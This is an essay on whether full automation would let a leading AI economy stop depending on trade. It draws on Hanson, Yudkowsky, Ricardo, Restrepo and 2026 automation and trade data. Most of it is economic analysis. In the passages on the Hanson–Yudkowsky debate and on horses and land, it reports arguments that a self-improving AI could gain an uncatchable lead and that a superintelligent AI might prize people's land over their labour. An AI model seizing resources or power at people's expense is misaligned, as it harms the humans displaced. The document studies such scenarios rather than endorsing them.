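# Whether full automation frees a leading AI economy from dependence on trade and specialization

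## The question and its terms

The leading economies of the past two centuries all drew on other countries for workers, parts, raw materials, customers and ideas. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much of that dependence would survive if machines could do all work. A country whose AI systems and robots can do any job more cheaply than a person might still design its own computer chips but make them with foreign machines. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The country would no longer need anybody's labour, but it would need those machines at least until its own engineers, human or artificial, had learned to build them. The dispute is about how long that would take, what it would cost in the meantime, and whether there is anything the country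 could never supply for itself.

Much of the interest in the question comes from a worry about concentrated power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other respects sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious route to such a lead. The researcher Tom Davidson described another in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The country ahead in AI might grow until every other economy was negligible beside its own, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this outcome. One natural reply is that such a country could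 not get far alone, since it would depend on the countries it was leaving behind.

### Terms

*Full automation* means that AI and robots can do every cognitive and physical task at lower cost than human workers. A robot that can lay bricks but costs more per wall than a bricklayer does not meet the definition. The definition covers only labour, so a fully automated economy may still be short of copper, electricity, factory space or time, and may lack knowledge that foreign suppliers keep secret.

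*The leader* is the country, bloc or firm with the most capable AI and the most automated economy. In the Forethought essay, this is mostly the United States or China, or a bloc of the United States and its allies. Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably be the leader but probably would not be. *The rest of the world* means all other economies together, whether or not they trade with one another. If they do trade, the leader faces something close to a single large rival. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so all other economies combined are about three times its size.

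*Autarky* means having no imports or exports. No large modern economy is in autarky, but economists use it as a baseline for measuring the *gains from trade*, which are the real income an economy has with trade beyond what it would have in autarky. *Replacement time* is how long the leading AI economy would need to replace an imported input with one made at home.

To *outgrow the world* is to reach and keep a share of world output so large, usually put at 99%, that all other economies together are minor. A leader that began with a quarter of world output would have to grow almost 300-fold relative to everyone else combined to reach 99%. Outgrowing the world is different from having a decisive strategic advantage. A country might dominate others by military force with a far smaller share of output, and a country with 99% might still have neighbours with nuclear weapons.

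### Benefiting from trade, needing it, and outgrowing everyone

People arguing about this subject often conflate three claims. The first is that trade benefits the leader, which is true whenever the leader gains anything from trade. The second is that the leader needs trade, meaning that without it the leader could never keep its economy running and growing, or could do so only after a delay long enough to lose its lead. The third is that the leader can outgrow the world.

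A country can benefit from trade without needing it. Suppose a cold country imports all its coffee and spends 0.5% of national income on it. Growing coffee at home in heated greenhouses would cost five times as much. If imports stopped, people could drink as much coffee as before by spending another 2% of national income a year, and the loss would be smaller if some of them switched to tea.

Suppose instead that the country spends the same 0.5% of its income on lithography machines. It cannot buy a domestic version, even at five times the price. Until its engineers can build one that works, it cannot add more of the most advanced chip factories, the machines it already owns run short of spare parts, and every industry that needs new chips has to wait. The import bill is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how long the import takes to replace and how much other production depends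 on it, so the size of a country's trade is a poor guide to its dependence.

Outgrowing the world is different from being self-sufficient. Two self-sufficient countries that both grow at 3% a year keep the same relative size, so self-sufficiency does not by itself move either towards 99%. A leader that could not build lithography machines might still reach 99% if ASML kept selling them to it. Davidson's argument in the Forethought essay relies on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. The objection he finds hardest to answer is that other countries would copy the leader's technology, but he thinks a leader could overcome its lack of self-sufficiency with an acceptable sacrifice.

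### The argument in premises

The case that a future leader could do without everyone else can be put in four steps.

1. Past leaders needed other economies for labour, for specialized inputs, for a market larger than their own, and for knowledge.
2. Full automation would let a leader supply all four at home.
3. The leader has no other need that only the rest of the world can meet.
4. So a leader with full automation need not stay tied to the rest of the world.

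Premise 1 is a historical claim, and the main evidence for it is Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. Even if it is true, it may not fully explain why no leader pulled away permanently. The Forethought essay cites Japan and China, which for long stretches grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that others had already developed. If such imitation limited past leaders' advantage as much as their own needs did, meeting those needs at home would remove only one of the two limits.

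Premise 2 contains four predictions, of which the one about labour is the safest. Once machines do every task more cheaply than people, a leading economy can add workers by building more machines, although it may have to import the chips, motors and magnets they contain.

Specialized inputs are harder. Davidson accepts that no country could make advanced semiconductors on its own today without a massive short-term loss of productivity, and he imagines the United States having to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more chips. An AI as able as ASML's engineers would still have to acquire what they know, then build the equipment, test it and find out why it fails. The best evidence on how quickly an AI could do this comes from chipmaking, from companies such as Ford that tried to own every stage of production, and from work on self-replicating machinery.

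A large market lets a producer spread the cost of design and tooling over more units. A leader that gave up its foreign customers would need a large enough home market for its own industries. It might well have one after a period of very fast growth, but it would be short of buyers at the start, when it was trying to replace its imports. Economists' evidence on how costs fall with scale helps show how serious that shortage would be. A leader with enough capable AI researchers could also generate new knowledge at home, and AI's progress on research tasks is the most direct test of whether it will have such researchers.

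The conclusion depends on premise 3, which is easy to leave unstated. Better AI cannot move ore deposits or farmland. Data on energy, minerals and land therefore test this premise, as do estimates of how far recycling and substitution could stretch a leader's domestic resources. The Forethought essay itself gives some reasons to doubt a quick exit from trade. Davidson expects abundant AI labour to be most valuable when combined with human manual work, factories and raw materials. Most of these are outside the United States, so he expects a great deal of trade.

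The conclusion in step 4 is also narrow. It is that the leader does not need trade, which leaves open whether the leader would benefit from it. The theory of comparative advantage does not refute this conclusion, because it explains only why a country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading. To refute it, a critic has to find an import that would take so long to replace, or a resource so unevenly spread, that a fully automated leader would be stuck without it. The conclusion also does not establish that the leader can outgrow the world. That depends on growth rates, how quickly the leader's technology spreads, and the terms its suppliers can extract while it still needs them.

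### How far automation has come by late 2026

No economy is fully automated, and most of the good measurements cover work that a person can do at a computer. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) can complete paid freelance projects. The index has 240 projects, worth $144,000 together, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version at least as good.

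The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models may not account for the whole gain, because the Center had also paired them with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described an upgraded model with better coding and reasoning, so the July scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

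A sixfold rise in about eight months is very fast, but Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. The evaluators also judge quality but not cost, which is half of the definition of full automation. Freelance projects may be easier for AI than ordinary jobs, since each is self-contained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

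To supply its own knowledge, a leader would need automated systems to do work such as AI research well, and the main source on how well they do it is the AI companies' measurements of themselves. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose what to work on and which results to pursue. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once.

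OpenAI repeated the exercise in November with a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported these estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

| Task, by time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation.

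The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also published by METR, reports that the abilities that matter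 for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

One of OpenAI's survey results bears directly on the country with the foreign lithography machines. OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their best coding agents, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, as EconoTimes reported. They would thus give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power. OpenAI had already suggested in September that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. If that is right, cheap cognitive labour makes a leader's supply of chips more valuable, along with the equipment that the leader cannot yet make.

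Automation of physical work lags behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, though self-driving vehicles are a notable exception. A leading AI economy that wanted to replace its imports today would therefore still need people to do much of the building.

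## Why past leaders did not outgrow the rest of the world

Britain industrialized before any other country, yet it never came close to producing half of the world's output. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the groups that began each great acceleration in growth gained an advantage over everyone else, but a smaller one each time. Early humans gained a larger advantage over rival species than the first farmers did over hunters, and the first industrial countries gained a smaller one still. Hanson therefore expected an acceleration caused by AI to produce only moderate inequality, not a single AI in a basement taking over the world.

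Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, so much depends on whether his three explanations for it are right: fewer human generations in each doubling of the economy, better sharing of information, and greater interdependence. Each rests partly on facts about human workers, which full automation would change.

### Generations per doubling

Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted two models to estimates of world output over the past two million years. The table gives the range of his doubling times and converts them into 25-year generations.

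| Growth mode | Doubling time | Generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 to 230,000 years | about 9,000 |
| Farming | 860 to 909 years | about 35 |
| Industry | 6 to 15 years | less than 1 |

A group with a better way of life pulls ahead a little in each generation, so its final lead depends on how many generations pass before others find something similar. Hanson supposes that this delay is a fixed fraction of the doubling time. If the fraction is a tenth and the group grows 1% more per generation than its neighbours, the delay in the hunting era would last about 900 generations, and the group would grow almost 8,000-fold relative to its neighbours. In the farming era the delay would last three or four generations, for a gain of less than 4%. In the industrial era it would last eighteen months at most, and the gain would be negligible.

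Hanson admits that this explanation is sensitive to generation times, and automation could shorten them greatly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that people could build machine workers much faster than they can raise and educate a child, and could train a few machines intensively and then copy the best. If the economy doubled every month and starting a new copy took an hour, each doubling would span about 700 generations, twenty times as many as in the farming era.

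However, every copy needs a chip to run on, and physical work needs robots. If the supply of chips and robots limits the workforce and doubles about as fast as the economy, there is only about one generation per doubling, much as there is now. Automation would undermine this explanation if software were the bottleneck, but would leave it mostly intact if hardware were.

### Sharing information

Groups that can learn from one another adopt each other's discoveries and survive, whereas without such learning a discovery spreads only if the group that made it grows and displaces the others. Hanson thinks people have become steadily better at learning from other groups. In a 1998 paper, he tentatively suggested that farming relied on seeds and tools passing between neighbours, while industry relied on networks of specialists who write to each other. He went further in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation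 with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, where he named new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies, as the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, the communication that made industry grow so fast also made it hard for one country to keep its discoveries to itself.

But published knowledge does not reach everyone equally. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Mali's output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Mali did not catch up despite two centuries of access to the same journals. Information sharing is a much better explanation of why Britain did not leave France and Germany behind than of why poor countries are so far behind.

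Automation could make leaks of knowledge rarer, because human engineers spread what they know when they emigrate, change jobs or talk to friends, and AI workers need not do any of this. A reader who commented on *Outside View of Singularity* added that rivals can usually reverse-engineer a farming method or a machine, but an AI's code can stay on its owner's server. Each leak could do far more damage, however. A foreign firm that lured away a British mechanic got one mechanic, while a thief who copied the files of a leader's best AI would get as many engineers as the thief had chips to run. Hanson simply presumed that strong security would prevent bootleg copies.

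### Interdependence

Hanson's remaining explanation is that competitors find it harder to displace each other when they are interdependent. A country can keep up with an innovator by copying the innovation or by selling goods used with it. For example, a country that cannot build power looms can sell wool to one that can, and its income rises as the mills expand.

His example is Britain, though he treats Western Europe as the unit that industrialized. In his account, Britain started the process but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders. Even that larger advantage was not decisive. He told Open Philanthropy that Europeans still needed to trade with people who were better at other things, and that this trade spread European innovations.

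Hanson gives no figures for Britain's gain on its neighbours, and he probably understates it. Forethought estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If Britain had only kept pace with its neighbours, Western Europe's share would also have risen eightfold. That is possible only if Western Europe began with less than an eighth of world output, and it almost certainly began with more. So Britain seems to have pulled well ahead of its neighbours for a time, but they industrialized too, despite British bans on exporting machinery. This shows that a first mover can gain a lot without leaving its neighbours behind for good. That is a weaker claim than Hanson's, but it is still a reason to doubt that an early lead will last.

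Some of this interdependence comes from the limits of human workers. A person needs years to learn a trade. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, also observed that specialists are far better at improving their specialty when they work near each other. Regions therefore concentrate on a few industries and import what they don't make. A leader with AI workers could copy an existing skill as often as it liked, so it would not have to choose which trades to teach a limited population.

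Very fast growth would also make long-distance trade more expensive, and Hanson expected it to encourage local production. World output now doubles about every fifteen years, so capital tied up in a cargo for a month misses less than half a percent of growth. If output doubled every month, that capital could have doubled elsewhere in the same time.

Cheap labour would do less about the other causes of interdependence, such as foreign ore deposits and suppliers' trade secrets.

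### Could one project out-innovate the world?

Hanson developed these ideas partly in a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought a single AI project might improve its own system so quickly that it overtook everyone else. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson argued that a project has to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to overtake it, and he could not see how a small project would do that.

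His main reason was that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate modules. A system that was much better at all of these tasks would need thousands of better modules. He thought this was more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. He compared expecting it from one project to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal, and then imagining a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

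Hanson also thought secrecy would seriously hurt such a project. If it kept its discoveries to itself, nobody else could build on them, but it would lose the revenue from selling them, which it needed to grow. Any feedback loop in which better software helps write better software would also be running outside the project.

The argument about modules looks weaker now than it did in 2014, because AI companies train one general model to write code, do research and much else, and a better training method can improve all of these at once. Hanson's objection that progress in algorithms seems to depend on progress in hardware has held up better (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). OpenAI's suggestion that computing power may increasingly limit its research is consistent with this objection, and a project that needs more and more chips has to buy them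 from someone else.

A leader loses something by keeping its technology secret, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. A reader of Hanson's post *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"* pointed out that a company like Google can use everyone else's technology while keeping some of its own private, and gives up only the money it could have made by sharing. AI companies have since earned much of that money anyway by selling access to their models without handing over the models themselves.

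In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks why the country that knows the most doesn't get further and further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He argues that improvements made in one country soon spread to others. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. By contrast, the ancestors of humans kept pulling away from chimpanzees because genes for better brains could not pass from one species to the other.

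Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI could be more like the early humans than like a country. Its improvements might be too specific to its own design for any other AI to use, and its developers might not publish them anyway. He puts even more weight on the returns from using a smarter system to build a still smarter one. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. If improvements to an AI multiplied in the same way, and fast enough, a project seven days ahead could gain a lead that no rival could close.

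He also describes the opposite extreme, in which many similar AIs trade improvements and each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself. He admits that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. That example and Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike persuaded him that this outcome was "not completely unthinkable", although he still leaned towards a single winner.

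Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree about why past leaders stayed within reach of their rivals. They disagree about whether an AI project could both keep its improvements private and generate more of them than everyone else combined. It would need to do both, because a secretive project that made discoveries at an ordinary rate would fall behind. The evidence so far favours Hanson on privacy. Forethought notes, for example, that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American companies' training techniques. The speed of self-improvement is harder to judge from past cases, since no earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself.

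### Societies cut off from one another

If the spread of knowledge across borders keeps leaders from pulling further ahead, gaps should widen between societies that have no contact. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested a closely related prediction. Any number of people can use the same idea, so a society with more people should have more inventors and make faster technological progress. Kremer found that among societies with no possibility of technological contact, those with larger initial populations did progress faster.

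The end of the last Ice Age, about 12,000 years ago, separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's comparison of their technology in 1500. The Old World, which had the most land, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers, and those on the much smaller island of Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and bone needles.

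The history of isolated regions fits Yudkowsky's account well, because large gaps opened up where knowledge could not travel. But the smallest isolated society ended up furthest behind, which suggests that a country that cuts itself off also risks falling behind. Hanson made the same observation in 1999 about small regions in general. This history is limited evidence for either argument, because it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

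A leader that cut itself off while all other countries kept exchanging ideas would be the smaller society in this comparison, at least by population. Automation could reverse that, because Kremer's argument depends on the number of inventors, and once AI systems do the inventing, that number depends on chips and electricity instead of births. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but with most of the world's advanced chips it could have most of the world's researchers.

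### From a small project to a large country

Hanson aimed most of these arguments at a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale", in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. *Dreams of Autarky* also mentions a small country or a large corporation. The United States and China are much larger than any of these. A project with a thousandth of world output would have to grow about a thousandfold relative to everyone else to match their combined output. A country with a quarter of world output would have to grow threefold, and Davidson suggests that Britain's rise is a precedent for growth of that size.

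The argument about modules also applies less to a large country, because much of the interdependence that Hanson describes could exist inside its borders. Such a country already has thousands of firms and laboratories working on different parts of the problem, and they can sell their discoveries to one another without any revenue leaving the country.

The rest of the world would still have an advantage from its size. In the comments on his Forethought essay, Davidson explained that a single AI company would need to overtake the rest of the world in physical capital before the rest of the world caught up with its AI. With more factories, the rest of the world would make more robots in its next doubling than the company had ever made, learn more from making them, and then grow faster. The same reasoning applies to a country with a quarter of the world's factories, although the gap in factories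 is much smaller and Davidson thinks smarter AI might learn more from each robot it builds.

A country is worse than a small project at keeping secrets. A single company can decide which technologies to sell, but a country's firms compete with each other for foreign customers. Forethought expects this competition to spread the leader's technology unless the government makes a large effort to stop it.

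## Comparative advantage when one economy is better at everything

In Hanson's account, Europeans kept trading with other peoples because those peoples were better at some things. A fully automated leading economy might be better than its partners at everything, but it could still gain by buying from them, for reasons that the English economist David Ricardo explained in 1817.

### Ricardo's result

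Suppose a worker in the leading economy can make 100 units of software or 20 castings (shaped metal parts) in a day, and a foreign worker can make 1 unit of software or 2 castings. The leader has an *absolute advantage* in both goods because its workers need less time to make each one. But its workers are 100 times as productive as foreign workers at software and only 10 times as productive at castings.

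The *opportunity cost* of a good is what a producer gives up to make one more unit of it. A worker in the leading economy who makes 20 castings gives up 100 units of software, or 5 units per casting. A foreign worker who makes 2 castings gives up 1 unit of software, or 0.5 units per casting. Foreign workers therefore have a *comparative advantage* in castings, meaning they can make them at a lower opportunity cost. The leader has a comparative advantage in software.

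Both sides gain at any price between 0.5 and 5 units of software per casting. At either end of that range, one side gets the whole gain:

| Price of a casting, in software | Leader's saving per casting | Software a foreign worker can buy with a day's castings | Leader's wage as a multiple of the foreign wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The economist Paul Samuelson named comparative advantage when asked for an economic law that was both true and non-trivial. Less productive workers can compete because they earn less. Ruffin, in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage*, derives the limits on wages from the same four productivity figures. The leader's wage has to be between 10 and 100 times the foreign wage, which are also its smallest and largest productivity advantages. If the ratio were below 10, the leader's firms could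 undersell foreigners in both goods, and if it were above 100, foreigners could undersell the leader in both.

### A larger leader gains relatively less

Copying AI workers does not change the leader's opportunity costs. Ten thousand identical workers can make 1,000,000 units of software or 200,000 castings, so making one casting still means giving up 5 units of software. An upgrade that tripled every worker's productivity at both goods would not change that ratio either. The leader can still save by buying foreign castings, however many workers it adds.

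The saving matters less as the leader's workforce grows relative to the foreign one. If there are 100 foreign workers, they can make 200 castings a day. The leader saves at most 4.5 units of software on each casting, or 900 in total. A leader with 100 workers has an income of 10,000 units, so the gain is at most 9%. With 10,000 workers it is at most 0.09%. The ceiling is 9% multiplied by the number of foreign workers per leader's worker. If the AI workforce doubled every year and the foreign workforce stayed the same, the ceiling would fall about a thousandfold in ten years.

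In a competitive market the leader would probably get even less. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on economies where AI can do all work, points out that a country much larger than its partner makes both goods itself, so its own costs set the price. Suppose the leader uses one casting for every ten units of software. With 10,000 workers it needs almost 67,000 castings a day, and foreigners can supply only 200, or 0.3%. It makes the rest itself, giving up 5 units of software for each, so foreign sellers can also charge 5. The leader then saves nothing by trading, while each foreign worker can buy ten units of software with a day's work instead of making one. The leader's buyers would have to act together to capture part of the 900-unit gain, for example through a tariff.

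Restrepo also uses the imbalance in size to argue that a growing AI economy would automate every task that growth depends on. This corrects a common reading of Ricardo, in which AI would specialize in what it does best and leave the rest to people. If AI made only software and people made all the castings, software output would multiply while the supply of castings stayed fixed, and the shortage would soon hold back the whole economy. AI might still leave people some tasks that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or crafts.

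All this assumes that the leader can make castings itself, which limits its gain from importing them because it never has to give up more than 5 units for one. That limit doesn't apply to importing a lithography machine that it cannot yet build.

### Transaction costs and shared technology

Trade takes effort, which can outweigh a small gain. The leader will stop buying foreign castings if shipping, inspection and paperwork take more than the 4.5 units of software it can save on each. One day of a worker's labour in the leading economy is worth 100 units, so 4.5 units is 0.045 of a day, compared with the 0.05 of a day needed to make the casting at home. The leader should therefore buy abroad unless dealing with the foreigner takes nearly as much of its labour as making the casting.

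This condition becomes harder to meet when workers get faster, but not when there are more of them. Suppose that inspecting a foreign casting takes a hundredth of a worker's day, enough time to make 1 unit of software. If the leader's workers become ten times as productive at both goods, making a casting still means giving up 5 units of software, but inspecting a foreign one now means giving up 10, so the trade is no longer worthwhile. It would become worthwhile again if AI also made inspection ten times as fast. AI can probably speed up inspection and paperwork greatly, but there will still be delays while a ship arrives or a person replies. Those delays are a better reason than the leader's higher productivity to expect less trade.

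Trade in castings would also end if foreigners adopted all of the leader's technology, because a casting would then cost 5 units of software everywhere. But relative costs can converge long before productivity does. Suppose foreigners got better only at writing software, and could make either 10 units of software or 2 castings a day. They would be only a tenth as productive as the leader at both, but neither side would gain from trade. Foreigners would be no worse off than when they traded, because they could now make as much software in a day as a day's castings could have bought at the best possible price.

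The effect depends on which technology spreads. If foreigners learned to make 20 castings a day but still only 1 unit of software, they would give up 0.05 units of software for each casting. A hundred of them could supply 2,000 castings, and the leader's maximum gain would rise from 900 units of software to 9,900. A leader that wanted cheap imports would therefore have a reason to share its manufacturing methods but not its methods for making software.

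### When AI labour can cross borders

Ricardo assumed that workers and capital stay in their own countries. By Ruffin's count, 485 of the 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of comparative advantage stress this immobility. In Ricardo's example, Portugal needs less labour than England to make either cloth or wine. He accepted that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both goods there. But he thought that attachment to home and fear for their property kept most capitalists from moving. AI workers have no attachment to home, although their owners may well worry about theft.

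Jones (1980), in *Comparative and Absolute Advantage*, worked out what happens when some inputs can move and others cannot. In his simplest model, labour stays at home and a second, "footloose" input goes wherever it earns the most. One good needs only labour, and the other needs labour and the footloose input. The cost of the second good, in units of the first, is:

*relative labour cost + (footloose input per unit × price of the footloose input)*

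Comparative advantage determines how labour costs compare across countries. A country whose workers are better at everything also pays them more, so only the ratio between their productivities in the two goods matters. For the internationally mobile input, absolute advantage matters, because the input has the same price everywhere and a country that gets more out of it has lower costs.

Jones's model can be applied to AI by treating AI labour as the footloose input and replacing labour with *immobile factors*, inputs such as land or ore that cannot move between countries. Suppose a refinery in a desert country has local costs of 1 and needs 2 units of AI labour, while a refinery in the leading economy has local costs of 2 but needs only 1 unit because its systems are better. If AI labour costs 3 per unit, the desert refinery's total cost is 7 and the leader's is 5. The totals are equal at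 a price of 1, and at 0.5 the desert refinery's total is 2 and the leader's is 2.5. As AI labour gets cheaper, local conditions matter more relative to skill in using it, so industry would increasingly locate where the immobile factors are best.

Jones's reasoning implies that if every input could move and the leader's technology worked only at home, all inputs would migrate to the leader. Ore deposits and farmland cannot move, so this extreme is impossible. AI labour is also less mobile than it looks. A copy of a model can cross a border in minutes, but it needs chips to run on there. It can instead run in a data centre at home and serve customers abroad, or operate a robot abroad by remote control if the connection is fast enough.

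The less productive country can still have something to sell even if some inputs move between countries. Ruffin credits Murray Kemp and Jones with showing that Ricardo's insight survives even if capital moves freely. In the castings example, the leader could send AI workers abroad, and foreign workers could still sell castings to them for up to 5 units of software. The exchange would then take place inside the foreign country. Ruffin adds the condition that people's real income must be high enough for them to survive.

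### Horses, land and scarce computing power

After cars and tractors arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but in most cases the work no longer paid for their feed and pasture. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it does not guarantee that the pay will cover the cost of living. Under full automation, Ricardo's mechanism would keep some people in work because wages can fall until they are cheaper than machines again. But wages cannot stay below what people need to live on unless the workers have some other income.

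Competition for land makes the problem worse. A foreign worker in the example earns at most 10 units of software a day. Suppose the land that grows the worker's food rents for 3 units. As AI workers multiply, software becomes abundant but land does not, so the owner of a solar farm might offer 15 units for the same plot. A worker who rents the plot can no longer afford it, even with the same comparative advantage in castings, while one who owns it can stop making castings and live better on the rent. The leader would then be interested in its partner's land rather than its labour.

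Yudkowsky has used horses and land to argue that Ricardo's theorem offers people little protection from a superintelligent AI. He observed that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay that quotes him, argues that the theorem does not apply to such cases. Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, so his model assumes that each partner owns itself and can refuse to trade, which horses never could. If England had conquered Portugal, the English ruler would still have wanted to divide cloth and wine production efficiently, but might have paid the Portuguese nothing for their work. The essay accepts that Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but adds that they might have gained more by taking the land.

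The reply is right about the theorem, but it is comforting only to those who can refuse to let the leader use their land. A country that can defend its borders can charge the leader rent, and it would be free to do so in Davidson's scenario, where the leader attacks nobody. Its citizens who own no land might still be in the position of the horses, unless their government shared the rent with them.

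Economists who are more optimistic about wages point out that AI is scarce too. While computing power is limited, a chip that runs an AI making castings cannot also run one writing software, so a person who makes castings frees some of it for other work. In Restrepo's model, wages converge on the value of the computing power that it would take to replace the worker:

*wage = output from one more unit of computing power × units needed to do the worker's job*

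A foreign worker's two castings save an AI worker a tenth of a day, which is worth 10 units of software. This calculation gives the same limit on the foreign worker's pay as the earlier one.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. On those figures, the computers could stand in for 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which suggests that human labour would stay valuable for a long time. However, a particular job may require less computing than a whole brain performs, and computing power is growing quickly. In the long run, Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

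His model has no fixed supply of land, so a wage of 10 units always buys the same things. If land were included, the worker's pay could stay at 10 while rent rose from 3 to 15. Scarce computing power keeps wages above zero, but they may still be too low to live on. That scarcity also gives the leading economy a reason to keep hiring foreign workers in the early stages, when its chips are scarcest.

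### Imported labour services in 2026

The leader could most easily replace foreign labour in services delivered over the internet, because this would require no robots or factories. The United States buys a great deal of this work from India and the Philippines, and so far the volume has held up much better than the price.

India's software services exports rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). The United States, which has the leading AI companies, bought $119.7 billion of them, according to Free Press Journal's *US Accounts For Over Half Of India's Software Exports In FY26*. That is about 0.4% of American output and 54.1% of India's software services exports, compared with 52.9% in the Reserve Bank of India survey for the previous year. These figures imply that American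 purchases grew by about 11%, more than twice as fast as the year before.

Clients were also demanding steep price cuts, and Indian firms were increasingly charging for results instead of hours, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). The bank Nomura expects price cuts caused by AI to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), although it thinks the pressure could start to ease within two or three quarters. On a broader measure from the industry body Nasscom, technology exports grew from $233.3 billion to $264.4 billion, but Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) found that these companies had not shared in the boom.

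Under Ricardo's model, prices should fall before volumes do. If the leader's workers learned to make 40 castings a day instead of 20, the leader would give up 2.5 units of software to make each casting, and foreign sellers could charge no more than that. Trade would continue, but those sellers would earn less from it.

The evidence from call centres is more mixed. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved with other office work until the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. The timing suggests that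 AI is responsible but does not prove it.

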